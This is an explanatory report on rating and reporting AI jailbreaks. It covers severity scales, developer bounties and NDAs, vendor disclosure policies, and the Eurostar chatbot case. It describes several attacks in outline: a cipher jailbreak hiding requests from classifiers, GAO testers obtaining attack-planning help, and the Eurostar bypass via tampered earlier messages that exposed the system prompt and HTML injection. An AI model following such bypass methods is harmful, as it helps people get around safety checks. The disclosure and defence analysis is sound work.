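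The fact that Fable 5 wrote an exploit does not affect the rating, even though Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing. A jailbreak can therefore get the lowest rating even when a safeguard fails to do what its developer intended. Such a rating is reasonable for deciding how urgently to warn a government, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the safeguard works.

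The rating could change if someone tried the technique on harder code. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the search for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If Amazon's technique reliably got Fable 5 to do this, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. The simplicity of the prompts would raise the total.

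### What a moving baseline hides

Every new public model can raise the baseline of help that attackers already have, so a jailbreak's score can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, came within a few points of Mythos 5 on one cyber benchmark. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives an attacker no more help than Kimi does leaves the attacker no better off.

Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is a fair way to measure the harm added by that jailbreak, but it is not a good measure of the total danger. Suppose ten developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, and someone jailbreaks all ten. Each jailbreak might get a low rating because it adds little to the one before, even though attackers end up far more capable than when they started.

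Severity also depends heavily on whether the baseline includes other companies' jailbroken models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put their cost above $14,200. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok for $58, its abilities are arguably part of what attackers already have. Grok's weak safeguards would then lower the severity of jailbreaks in every other company's chatbot.

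A jailbreak's score can also rise. The persona jailbreak shared for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on V4-Pro, and a technique that carries over to a more capable model may give attackers something the older model could not. A broad jailbreak is therefore worth tracking even if it currently gives attackers nothing. On the CJS scale, however, a universal jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the same rating as a trick that worked once on one harmless task.

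An older scoring system takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI systems, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable, BM is the share of tested models that are vulnerable, RT is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and FD reflects the quality of the harmful output. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that works on every developer's models and every subject gets at least 7 out of 10 from the first three terms, even if an attacker could find everything in the answers elsewhere. Such a jailbreak would rate CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero.

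0DIN's formula suits a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note would score highly on it because they worked on so many chatbots. Anthropic's scale measures breadth by tasks and targets, not developers, so affecting eight companies would not raise their score there.

### Publication and discoverability

Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the technique and the model stay the same. A researcher using the scale to decide whether to publish has to calculate the level twice, once as if the technique stays confidential and once as if it is public.

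A developer can also blame the researcher for the higher severity level, while the researcher can cite the increase as proof of an important discovery. They would have less to argue about if every rating included its date and whether the technique was public at the time.

Confidential techniques that are easy to find are harder to score, because the draft gives a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret but full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, an American think tank. UK AISI's staff are specialists, but another skilled team might also need only hours. Amazon's simple technique was hard to score for the same reason until Moussouris and Fortune described it.

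FAR.AI's cost estimates avoid this problem, since the cost of a search doesn't depend on whether the finder talks about the result. But they apply to only one search method. FAR.AI's July search found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited one in August.

### Who does the scoring

The rule against lowering a severity level limits how far a developer can play down an embarrassing jailbreak, but the developer can still influence the four scores used to set the level. The capability gain score matters most because a zero ends the process. A developer can justify a zero by choosing easy test tasks or comparing its model with unusually capable rivals. Anthropic itself ran the comparison for Amazon's finding.

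Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running the scoring system for their own flaws. It recommends that an independent body take over, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that sets security guidance for software. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), then at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he or she has a stake in the recommendation, but the objection to self-grading doesn't depend on which organisation takes over. Techzine similarly complained that Anthropic was trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

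CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and decide how serious it is. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the technique). Depth, which has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. A jailbreak that lasts through a whole simulated break-in is more worrying than one that yields a single answer.

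Government assessors would have interests too. The NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls on Mythos before anyone jailbroke Fable 5. CNAS's requirement to reproduce the attack and test it on other models would help, particularly if the assessors published enough of the results for outsiders to check.

The US administration and Anthropic began work in June on shared criteria for assessing jailbreaks, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report based on one by Politico. The criteria were to cover how far a jailbreak had broken the safeguards, which abilities it exposed, its consequences for national and economic security, and when the government might intervene.

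### Violence, images and biological weapons

Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and it gives odd results for other kinds of harm. ChatGPT supplied no expert knowledge when it made Mindgard's pictures of murdered and frightened women, and people can make similar images with other tools, so the capability gain would be zero or close to it. But the harm comes from seeing the pictures, or from someone using them to frighten or humiliate another person, and the pictures are no less disturbing because other tools can make similar ones.

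Planning an attack is a harder case because both information and encouragement can do harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing on each. Two helped plan an attack with an explosive device, and the other two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

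The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable after it did research, carried out surveillance and consulted experts. But its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, so the result does not show how much the chatbots added. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four products.

On the CJS scale, such help might score low because it would not speed up an experienced bomb-maker. The more likely danger is an angry amateur who has never planned an attack. A scale for violence would need to give more weight to what a novice gains and to whether the chatbot encouraged the user.

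Capability gain makes more sense for biological weapons, where expertise is a real obstacle, but it is harder to measure because nobody can safely follow a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark covering CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and crime, offers a partial substitute. Using only unclassified information, experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts and, for each, four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer.

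A rubric of questions written for one particular request can separate a specific, dangerous answer from a vague one more reliably than a general harmfulness score. It could help an assessor judge capability gain, but because it grades only the answers, it would not show how easily an attacker could find or reuse the jailbreak. Breadth also matters in biology because making a weapon takes several difficult steps, and a jailbreak that unblocks only one of them leaves the attacker stuck at the next.

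### Lessons from CVSS

A CVSS score describes what an attacker can do to the flawed system, such as read its data or take control of it. A flaw doesn't score lower when another company's product has the same weakness. The CVSS base score covers the lasting properties of a flaw, while separate, optional measures cover things that change, such as whether working attack code is in circulation. Publishing an exploit therefore doesn't change the base score, but publishing a jailbreak can change its CJS level.

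Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS base score does not show whether criminals are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair requirements for federal agencies with SSVC, a decision procedure that takes more of this context into account.

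The same jailbreak can be a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot and a serious danger in a system that controls a company's servers. The CJS draft measures what the jailbreak unlocks in the model, so each business would have to work out the effect on its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, based on experience with CVSS.

Security teams can supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. It relies on data from many security companies. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data from chatbot developers' private logs.

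### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic still presented its scale as an early draft in late November 2026. That month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes it as a common method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* noted that it strongly resembled Anthropic's scale but had no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

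The forum's framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Showing severity and likelihood separately makes it easier to see when a rating has risen only because the technique became public. Capability gain also caps the final rating, so a jailbreak that adds little new capability cannot be rated critical just because it is well known and easy to use.

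The forum defines some scores more concretely than Anthropic's general descriptions do. For example, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without a redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A zero for discovery means an attacker would need a lot of computing power, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. The forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it under their ordinary policies.

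The baseline still changes, and the rules still come from the companies whose models need scoring. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. No developer outside the group that drafted Anthropic's scale appears to have adopted it.

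## What developers accept: bounties, confidentiality terms and exclusions

A severity scale helps only if a report reaches someone who can apply it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

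He had written to the address where the company, now called SpaceXAI, tells finders to report "model issues", which its bug bounty excludes. The essay does not name the model he attacked or mention a chemist's review of the answers. An automated reply doesn't prove that nobody read the email. But a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company has fixed the flaw, and so has no good way to judge when it is safe to publish.

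### Three companies, one jailbreak

Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University kept a fuller record of his attempts in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). The paper describes a disguised-text jailbreak that makes harmful requests look like gibberish to a classifier. It worked in all five attempts on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly refused until he combined the technique with another known jailbreak, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers that lacked detail. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but enough to show each company that its model could be jailbroken.

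| Company | Where Rivasseau reported it | When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User-safety email address | April and 20 May | No meaningful feedback |
| OpenAI | Content-reporting form | 20 May | Replied within days, received a full transcript and passed his findings to the responsible teams |
| Google | Gemini's built-in reporting tool | Twice on 20 May | No reply |

Rivasseau then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses he had found on their papers. One answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams.

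He wrote that he had found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic had offered the user-safety address for this in 2024, but by 7 May 2026 its bug bounty policy listed a different address for jailbreaks. Mindgard had also written to Anthropic in April and received a form for appealing an account ban. Two unrelated finders having trouble in the same month is better evidence of a faulty reporting system than either case alone. In May, OpenAI answered Rivasseau but sent Mindgard only an automated reply about ChatGPT's violent pictures.

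The reports may have had some effect. By 5 June, Gemini's answers to the attack had become shorter and less detailed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 without an option the attack relied on, a change Rivasseau had recommended. He would like to believe his report played a part, but neither company told him whether it did, and the timing is weak evidence because both change their models for many reasons.

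Rivasseau's paper came out in September, more than 100 days after his May reports. That is longer than CERT/CC's 45-day limit. He explained the method but is withholding his code until the companies have suitable protections.

### Paid programmes for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons. Testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part.

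In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer five biosafety questions with one jailbreak prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. The company said it would tell participants if the list of models later changed, so people outside the programme may not know which models it now covers.

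Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024, when the programme was open only to invited testers, and $25,000 in 2025. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions, free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, and permission to attack it, which ordinary users lack.

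Each company judges the jailbreaks submitted to it. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to assess how detailed and accurate the answers are, and decides the reward at its sole discretion. OpenAI's five questions give testers a clearer target, but the company also has discretion over smaller awards for partial success. Developers have an incentive to grade strictly, because accepting a serious jailbreak costs them money and makes their safeguards look worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that testers can't see the rubric, which makes it hard to dispute a decision.

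Both programmes also favour testers who succeed first. Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, and OpenAI reserved its full April reward for the first complete success. A tester who finds the same jailbreak a week later could earn little or nothing and would still be bound by the NDA.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these programmes as covering CBRN weapons, but the published terms cover only biology. A jailbreak that produced only chemical weapons instructions would not qualify. A universal jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI might also work on biological questions, but he would have had to join the programme to receive the test set.

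Rivasseau's findings probably fell outside the bounties too. His tests focused on explosives, and he reported biological weapons instructions only from Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic had marked for retirement.

### Other ways to report to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but its terms are much more open than those for biology jailbreaks of Claude, which can pay $35,000 but require confidentiality. Anyone can submit a finding to the cyber programme without signing an NDA, and may publish it after coordinating the timing with the company.

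Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the programme in the same post as the end of the export controls and the creation of a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. But software security already had a practice of publishing flaws after a fix, which would also have made open terms easier for Anthropic to adopt in that field.

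Anthropic takes reports of other Claude jailbreaks by email. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but asks finders to send enough detail for staff to reproduce them. In the policy, Anthropic supports public disclosure in principle but tells researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for allowing publication. It is unclear whether all these terms apply to emailed jailbreaks, because the programme excludes jailbreaks.

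The same policy allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Anthropic's general disclosure policy encourages them to report separately to every affected company. Together, these rules seem to let a researcher tell Google that a technique works on Gemini, but perhaps not that it also works on Claude. The Gemini report would still give Google enough information to start on a fix.

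Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. Their complaint still holds for most companies, and a finder who submits a form may not get an answer.

OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty but excludes jailbreaks from it. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific, practical fix. Many serious jailbreaks are unlikely to meet the second condition, because fixing them often means retraining the model or adding a new classifier. Jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information do not qualify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. One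 OpenAI team handles both this programme and the company's ordinary security bounty and can move reports between them, so a report sent to the wrong one should still reach the right people.

### Google, SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft and Moonshot

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. Piao and colleagues quote two of its reasons: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

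The first reason makes sense for a security team that protects accounts and data, since the attacker has not touched anyone else's. But weapons advice usually endangers people outside the conversation. The second reason is a poor argument against accepting reports, because a company can block one dangerous technique even if it can never block them all. Google itself has made fixes to Gemini after private reports from FAR.AI.

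Google instead directs users to the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. Another was a legal form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might take no action. They found no place to describe how a jailbreak worked. Rivasseau was able to send details and screenshots through Gemini's reporting tool, so the options may vary, but he got no reply either.

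SpaceXAI and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Meta says it rejects some AI flaws partly because they "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to Piao and colleagues. That is a fair reason to reject a screenshot of one lucky attempt, but a weaker reason to reject a jailbreak that works in 80 of 100 recorded attempts.

Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues found that it had updated its AI rules more often than any other vendor in their study, but they do not specify its position on jailbreaks. Microsoft did change Copilot and credit Simonovich after Cato's report, so it accepts at least some jailbreak reports in practice. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, but its reported statements did not mention any rules for reporting jailbreaks.

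| Channel | Scope | Payment | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, accepted applicants only | Up to $50,000 | No, the NDA covers all findings | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, accepted applicants only | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not clearly allowed |
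| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, open to anyone | None | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic's email address | Other jailbreaks | None | After written confirmation, if the bug bounty's terms apply | Yes, about flaws in their own services |
| Google's in-product tools | Harmful or unlawful answers | None | No NDA | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Model issues | None | No NDA | No NDA |

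The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than how companies receive reports, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind can get the same grade even though Anthropic's cyber programme is very different from Google's thumbs-down button.

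### A study of 264 AI vendors

The best-known AI companies have better reporting arrangements than the rest of the industry. Piao and colleagues listed 264 vendors from nine AI product categories tracked by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's reporting rules on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in the standard file many websites use to publish a security contact. They then read the 168 policies they found and used archived versions to trace changes up to August 2025.

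A study of 264 vendors found no disclosure channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no money. The remaining 21 gave only a contact address or similar channel. Only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three groups:

| Group | Vendors | Share | Position on AI vulnerabilities |
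|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explain which AI flaws they accept or where to send them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accept security reports without specific AI rules |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Have no disclosure channel or reject AI reports |

Only seven of the vendors labelled restrictive had a policy that refused AI reports. The researchers could find no reporting channel at the other 96. A vendor labelled proactive may still reject jailbreaks. Google has that label because it explains its AI rules in detail, and OpenAI has it because it offers a separate route for problems that its bounty excludes.

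Policies accepted jailbreaking in 3 of 11 mentions, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 9 of 10 for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model. With so few mentions, one more acceptance would have raised the rate for jailbreaking from 27% to 36%. The clearer finding is that very few vendors mentioned jailbreaks, so most people who find one have to guess whether the company wants their report.

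A written policy is also an imperfect guide to what a company does. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy did not mention them. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timetable for responding to reports, but the study did not test whether companies met it. The study could not include the terms of private bounties, and it ended before Anthropic opened its cyber programme.

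OpenAI told researchers that model security problems did not suit bug bounties because they "cannot be fixed directly". Yet it now offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, which is no easier to fix than one that produces ransomware. The company evidently finds such reports worth paying for when the possible harm is serious enough. Limiting the bounty to biology also reduces the number of reports its staff have to check.

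### NDAs before and after a fix

An NDA helps keep a jailbreak from spreading before the developer can block it. Anyone can try a prompt posted on social media within minutes, but the developer may need weeks to train and test a classifier. An NDA also helps keep the test questions secret. If the harmful biological questions became public, developers could train models to refuse those particular questions without making the models safer in general, and the questions might give attackers ideas.

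Some secrecy about the method is reasonable even after a fix. Mindgard made small changes to its prompts and twice got round OpenAI's attempts to stop ChatGPT producing disturbing pictures. A technique that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's chatbot, or on an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded it.

The existing NDAs go much further than this. Anthropic's NDA bars testers from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. Testers may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to describe the models or the safeguards. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". As written, it would stop a tester from saying, for example, that OpenAI took six months to fix a jailbreak, even though this would not help an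 attacker.

The restrictions are also one-sided, because Anthropic may use or publish the data testers submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It can announce that its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of testing, while a tester who broke them needs the company's permission to reply. Even if Anthropic never abuses this power, outsiders cannot treat a lack of published jailbreaks as evidence that testers found none.

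Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, on bounties for ordinary software. She asks why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation about its faults, perhaps without being paid. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one called the NDA "a lot to ask". These comments show that some interested people dislike the terms, but not how many skilled testers stay away because of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the number of applicants who refuse to sign.

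Finders who refuse to sign an NDA can publish on X instead, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers do. The developer then gets no warning, and attackers get a working technique. An NDA meant to prevent leaks could therefore cause them if its terms drive away people who would have accepted a short embargo. Anthropic has also warned that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

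The effect on other vendors may be more serious. A universal jailbreak of Claude might also work on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but the biological bounty's terms do not clearly let the finder warn those chatbots' developers. Anthropic's general policy encourages researchers to report flaws elsewhere, but it is uncertain whether that overrides the NDA. A cautious tester would have to ask Anthropic first or not warn the other developers at all.

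A developer can warn its competitors about a jailbreak even when an NDA prevents the researcher who found it from doing so. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement does not oblige members to warn companies outside the forum, and the public does not know how often members use it.

A developer can also reduce the need for secrecy by having people attack something other than its live product. In early 2025, Anthropic tested new classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (HackerOne, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*). Later that year, it invited attacks on classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). A leaked jailbreak does less damage if no public chatbot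 is vulnerable to it, though testers would still need to check whether it works on existing products.

### Does fear of lawsuits explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may ignore jailbreak reports because replying could create evidence against them. Suppose someone reports that a chatbot explains how to make a poison, and a user later follows the instructions and kills a person. The victim's family could use the company's reply to argue that it knew of the danger and did too little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks.

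OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

This is good evidence that OpenAI cared about liability, but it doesn't connect that concern to an unanswered report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no internal message, former employee or court case showing that a company ignored a jailbreak for legal reasons. OpenAI's behaviour also fits the theory poorly, since it answered Rivasseau and accepted a complete transcript of his attack a month after testifying for the bill. Anthropic opposed the bill, yet it did not meaningfully answer his emails.

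Silence would be an unreliable legal defence. The report stays on the company's servers, and an automated reply helps prove when it arrived. A court might think worse of a company that received a warning and left it unread. Lawyers could still advise staff to say as little as possible, which may explain some terse or missing replies.

Ordinary disorganisation explains more of the known cases than legal caution does. Mindgard received the wrong form, and Rivasseau found a helpful Anthropic employee only by contacting researchers himself. Safety addresses probably also receive many complaints and weak reports, so a busy team could miss a serious one. xAI's handling of Barton-Cooper's report is harder to excuse, because he used the address the company had specified and says he included evidence of extremely dangerous output. Even in that case, it is unclear from the public evidence whether the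 cause was legal caution or a neglected inbox.

### Testers whom developers invite

Some testers can contact a developer directly instead of sending a report to a general address. FAR.AI deals directly with the developers whose models it tests and has personal contacts at others. Amazon reportedly took its bypass of Fable 5 directly to Anthropic, its business partner.

Invited testers do not control what developers do with their findings. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. An organisation that relies on developers for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, so it may accept a low severity rating or a delayed announcement that an independent finder would challenge in public.

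The public may learn little about a serious finding, as with the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name the finder or say whether OpenAI had invited the test. They also give no disclosure terms, success rate or fix date. A company that uses the model cannot tell from their account whether the jailbreak still works. The case also does not show whether invited testers get better results than outsiders, since the finder could have been either.

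A little more is public about UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. CNAS named the tester and reported how long the search took. That figure gives other companies some idea of how much effort a skilled attacker might need, and it could be published without revealing the prompt.

Independent finders sometimes have to arrange their own access to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they needed personal contacts at developers to draw attention to their findings. Rivasseau reached a developer by searching research papers for email addresses, but his report still depended on one employee's willingness to answer a stranger.

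## Eurostar's chatbot: legal risk for the person who reports

In June 2025, the British security firm Pen Test Partners reported four flaws in the customer-service chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel. Eurostar is a deployer, meaning a company that puts another developer's language model into its own product. After almost a month without a reply, Pen Test Partners contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. The firm says it was then told that its conduct could look like blackmail.

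### From the first email to publication

Ross Donald, the firm's head of core penetration testing, was planning a train trip when he noticed the chatbot's weak safeguards, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Nobody had hired him to test it. Most of the dates below come from Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarises an article in The Register.

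| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Donald emails the address in Eurostar's disclosure policy |
| 18 June | He writes again and gets no reply |
| 7 July | Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, contacts the head of security on LinkedIn |
| About a week later | Eurostar tells Munro to use the reporting programme, which Donald had already done |
| 31 July | The firm learns that Eurostar has no record of the report |
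| 22 December | The firm publishes, 194 days after its first email |

Willing reported in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (2025) that Eurostar had outsourced its disclosure programme after Donald's first email and opened a new page with a form. Donald wondered how many other reports were lost in the move. Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025).

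The blackmail remark came when Munro asked the head of security to confirm that the reports had arrived. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* gives the reply in Dutch, roughly "some see this as blackmail". This wording is vaguer than the accusation in the headlines, and the evidence for the remark comes from Pen Test Partners. In English law, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. None of the accounts mentions Munro making a threat or asking for money.

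Eurostar told City AM, for the article *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. It also said it had "addressed promptly" any issues found in early testing. This claim is hard to check without the dates of the fixes, and hard to reconcile with a report that went unanswered for weeks. Eurostar did not respond to the blackmail claim in the statements City AM printed.

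The accounts also differ on what Eurostar fixed. Willing wrote that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, while Briefly reports that Eurostar patched only some of the flaws. Donald said he did not know how Eurostar had fixed them or "if they even fully fixed every issue". Perhaps his original attacks had stopped working by December but he could not see what had changed on Eurostar's servers.

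### How the filter exposed a web flaw

Each time a customer sent a message, the browser sent Eurostar's server the whole conversation. A filter checked each new message and, if it passed, added a cryptographic signature, a code that the server could use to detect later changes. But the server checked only the newest message's signature. An attacker could alter earlier messages in their own browser and send a harmless new one, and the model would process the altered text as part of a trusted conversation.

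Once past the filter, Donald got the model to reveal its name and system prompt. He could also make it write HTML, the code used to build web pages. Eurostar had instructed the model to reply in HTML so that it could link to help articles, and the chat window displayed its replies without removing anything dangerous. Donald used harmless examples, but an attacker could have inserted a false link or a script for the browser to run.

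| Weakness | Type | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The server checked only the newest message | Safeguard that failed because of a web programming error | Eurostar |
| The model revealed its system prompt | Language-model weakness | The developer can reduce it through training, and Eurostar can keep secrets out of the prompt |
| The chat window displayed unchecked HTML | Ordinary web flaw | Eurostar |
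| The server accepted invented conversation and message numbers | Ordinary web flaw | Eurostar |

The filter made the HTML flaw harder to reach but did not remove it. If Eurostar had repaired only the signature check, anyone who found wording that got past the filter could still have used the chat window to run a script.

Donald did not show that these flaws endangered other customers. His code ran only in his own chat window. To attack someone else, he would have needed to plant code in a conversation that later opened in that person's browser. The unchecked conversation numbers might have made that possible, but Donald did not test the full attack. The leaked system prompt did little harm by itself, though it could help someone plan another attack if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to bookings or personal details.

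### What the developer and the deployer can each repair

When a developer improves a model's safeguards, every company that uses the model may benefit. But the deployer writes the system prompt, builds the web page and decides what the chatbot may do. Better refusal training might have made Eurostar's chatbot less likely to write malicious HTML, but the server would still have accepted altered messages.

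Lenovo had a similar problem with Lena, a support chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers found that an attacker could use Lena to steal session cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to a website. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), Lenovo patched the flaw. A website can block stolen cookies and stray scripts with ordinary programming, whichever model its chatbot uses.

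The deployer has a larger share of the work when a chatbot can act as well as talk. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, spent a few weekends testing companies' customer-service chatbots. Some offered to email the user a transcript without properly checking who was asking. Heaton wrote in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (2026) that De Ceukelaire could make them send what amounted to a phishing message from the company's own address. He earned more than $50,000 in bounties for this work, while Eurostar's policy offers no payment.

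Donald recommends giving a chatbot only the data and tools it needs. This is a deployer's most dependable protection because it limits the damage even when a jailbreak succeeds. Eurostar's chatbot could do very little, which is the main reason its flaws had no known victims.

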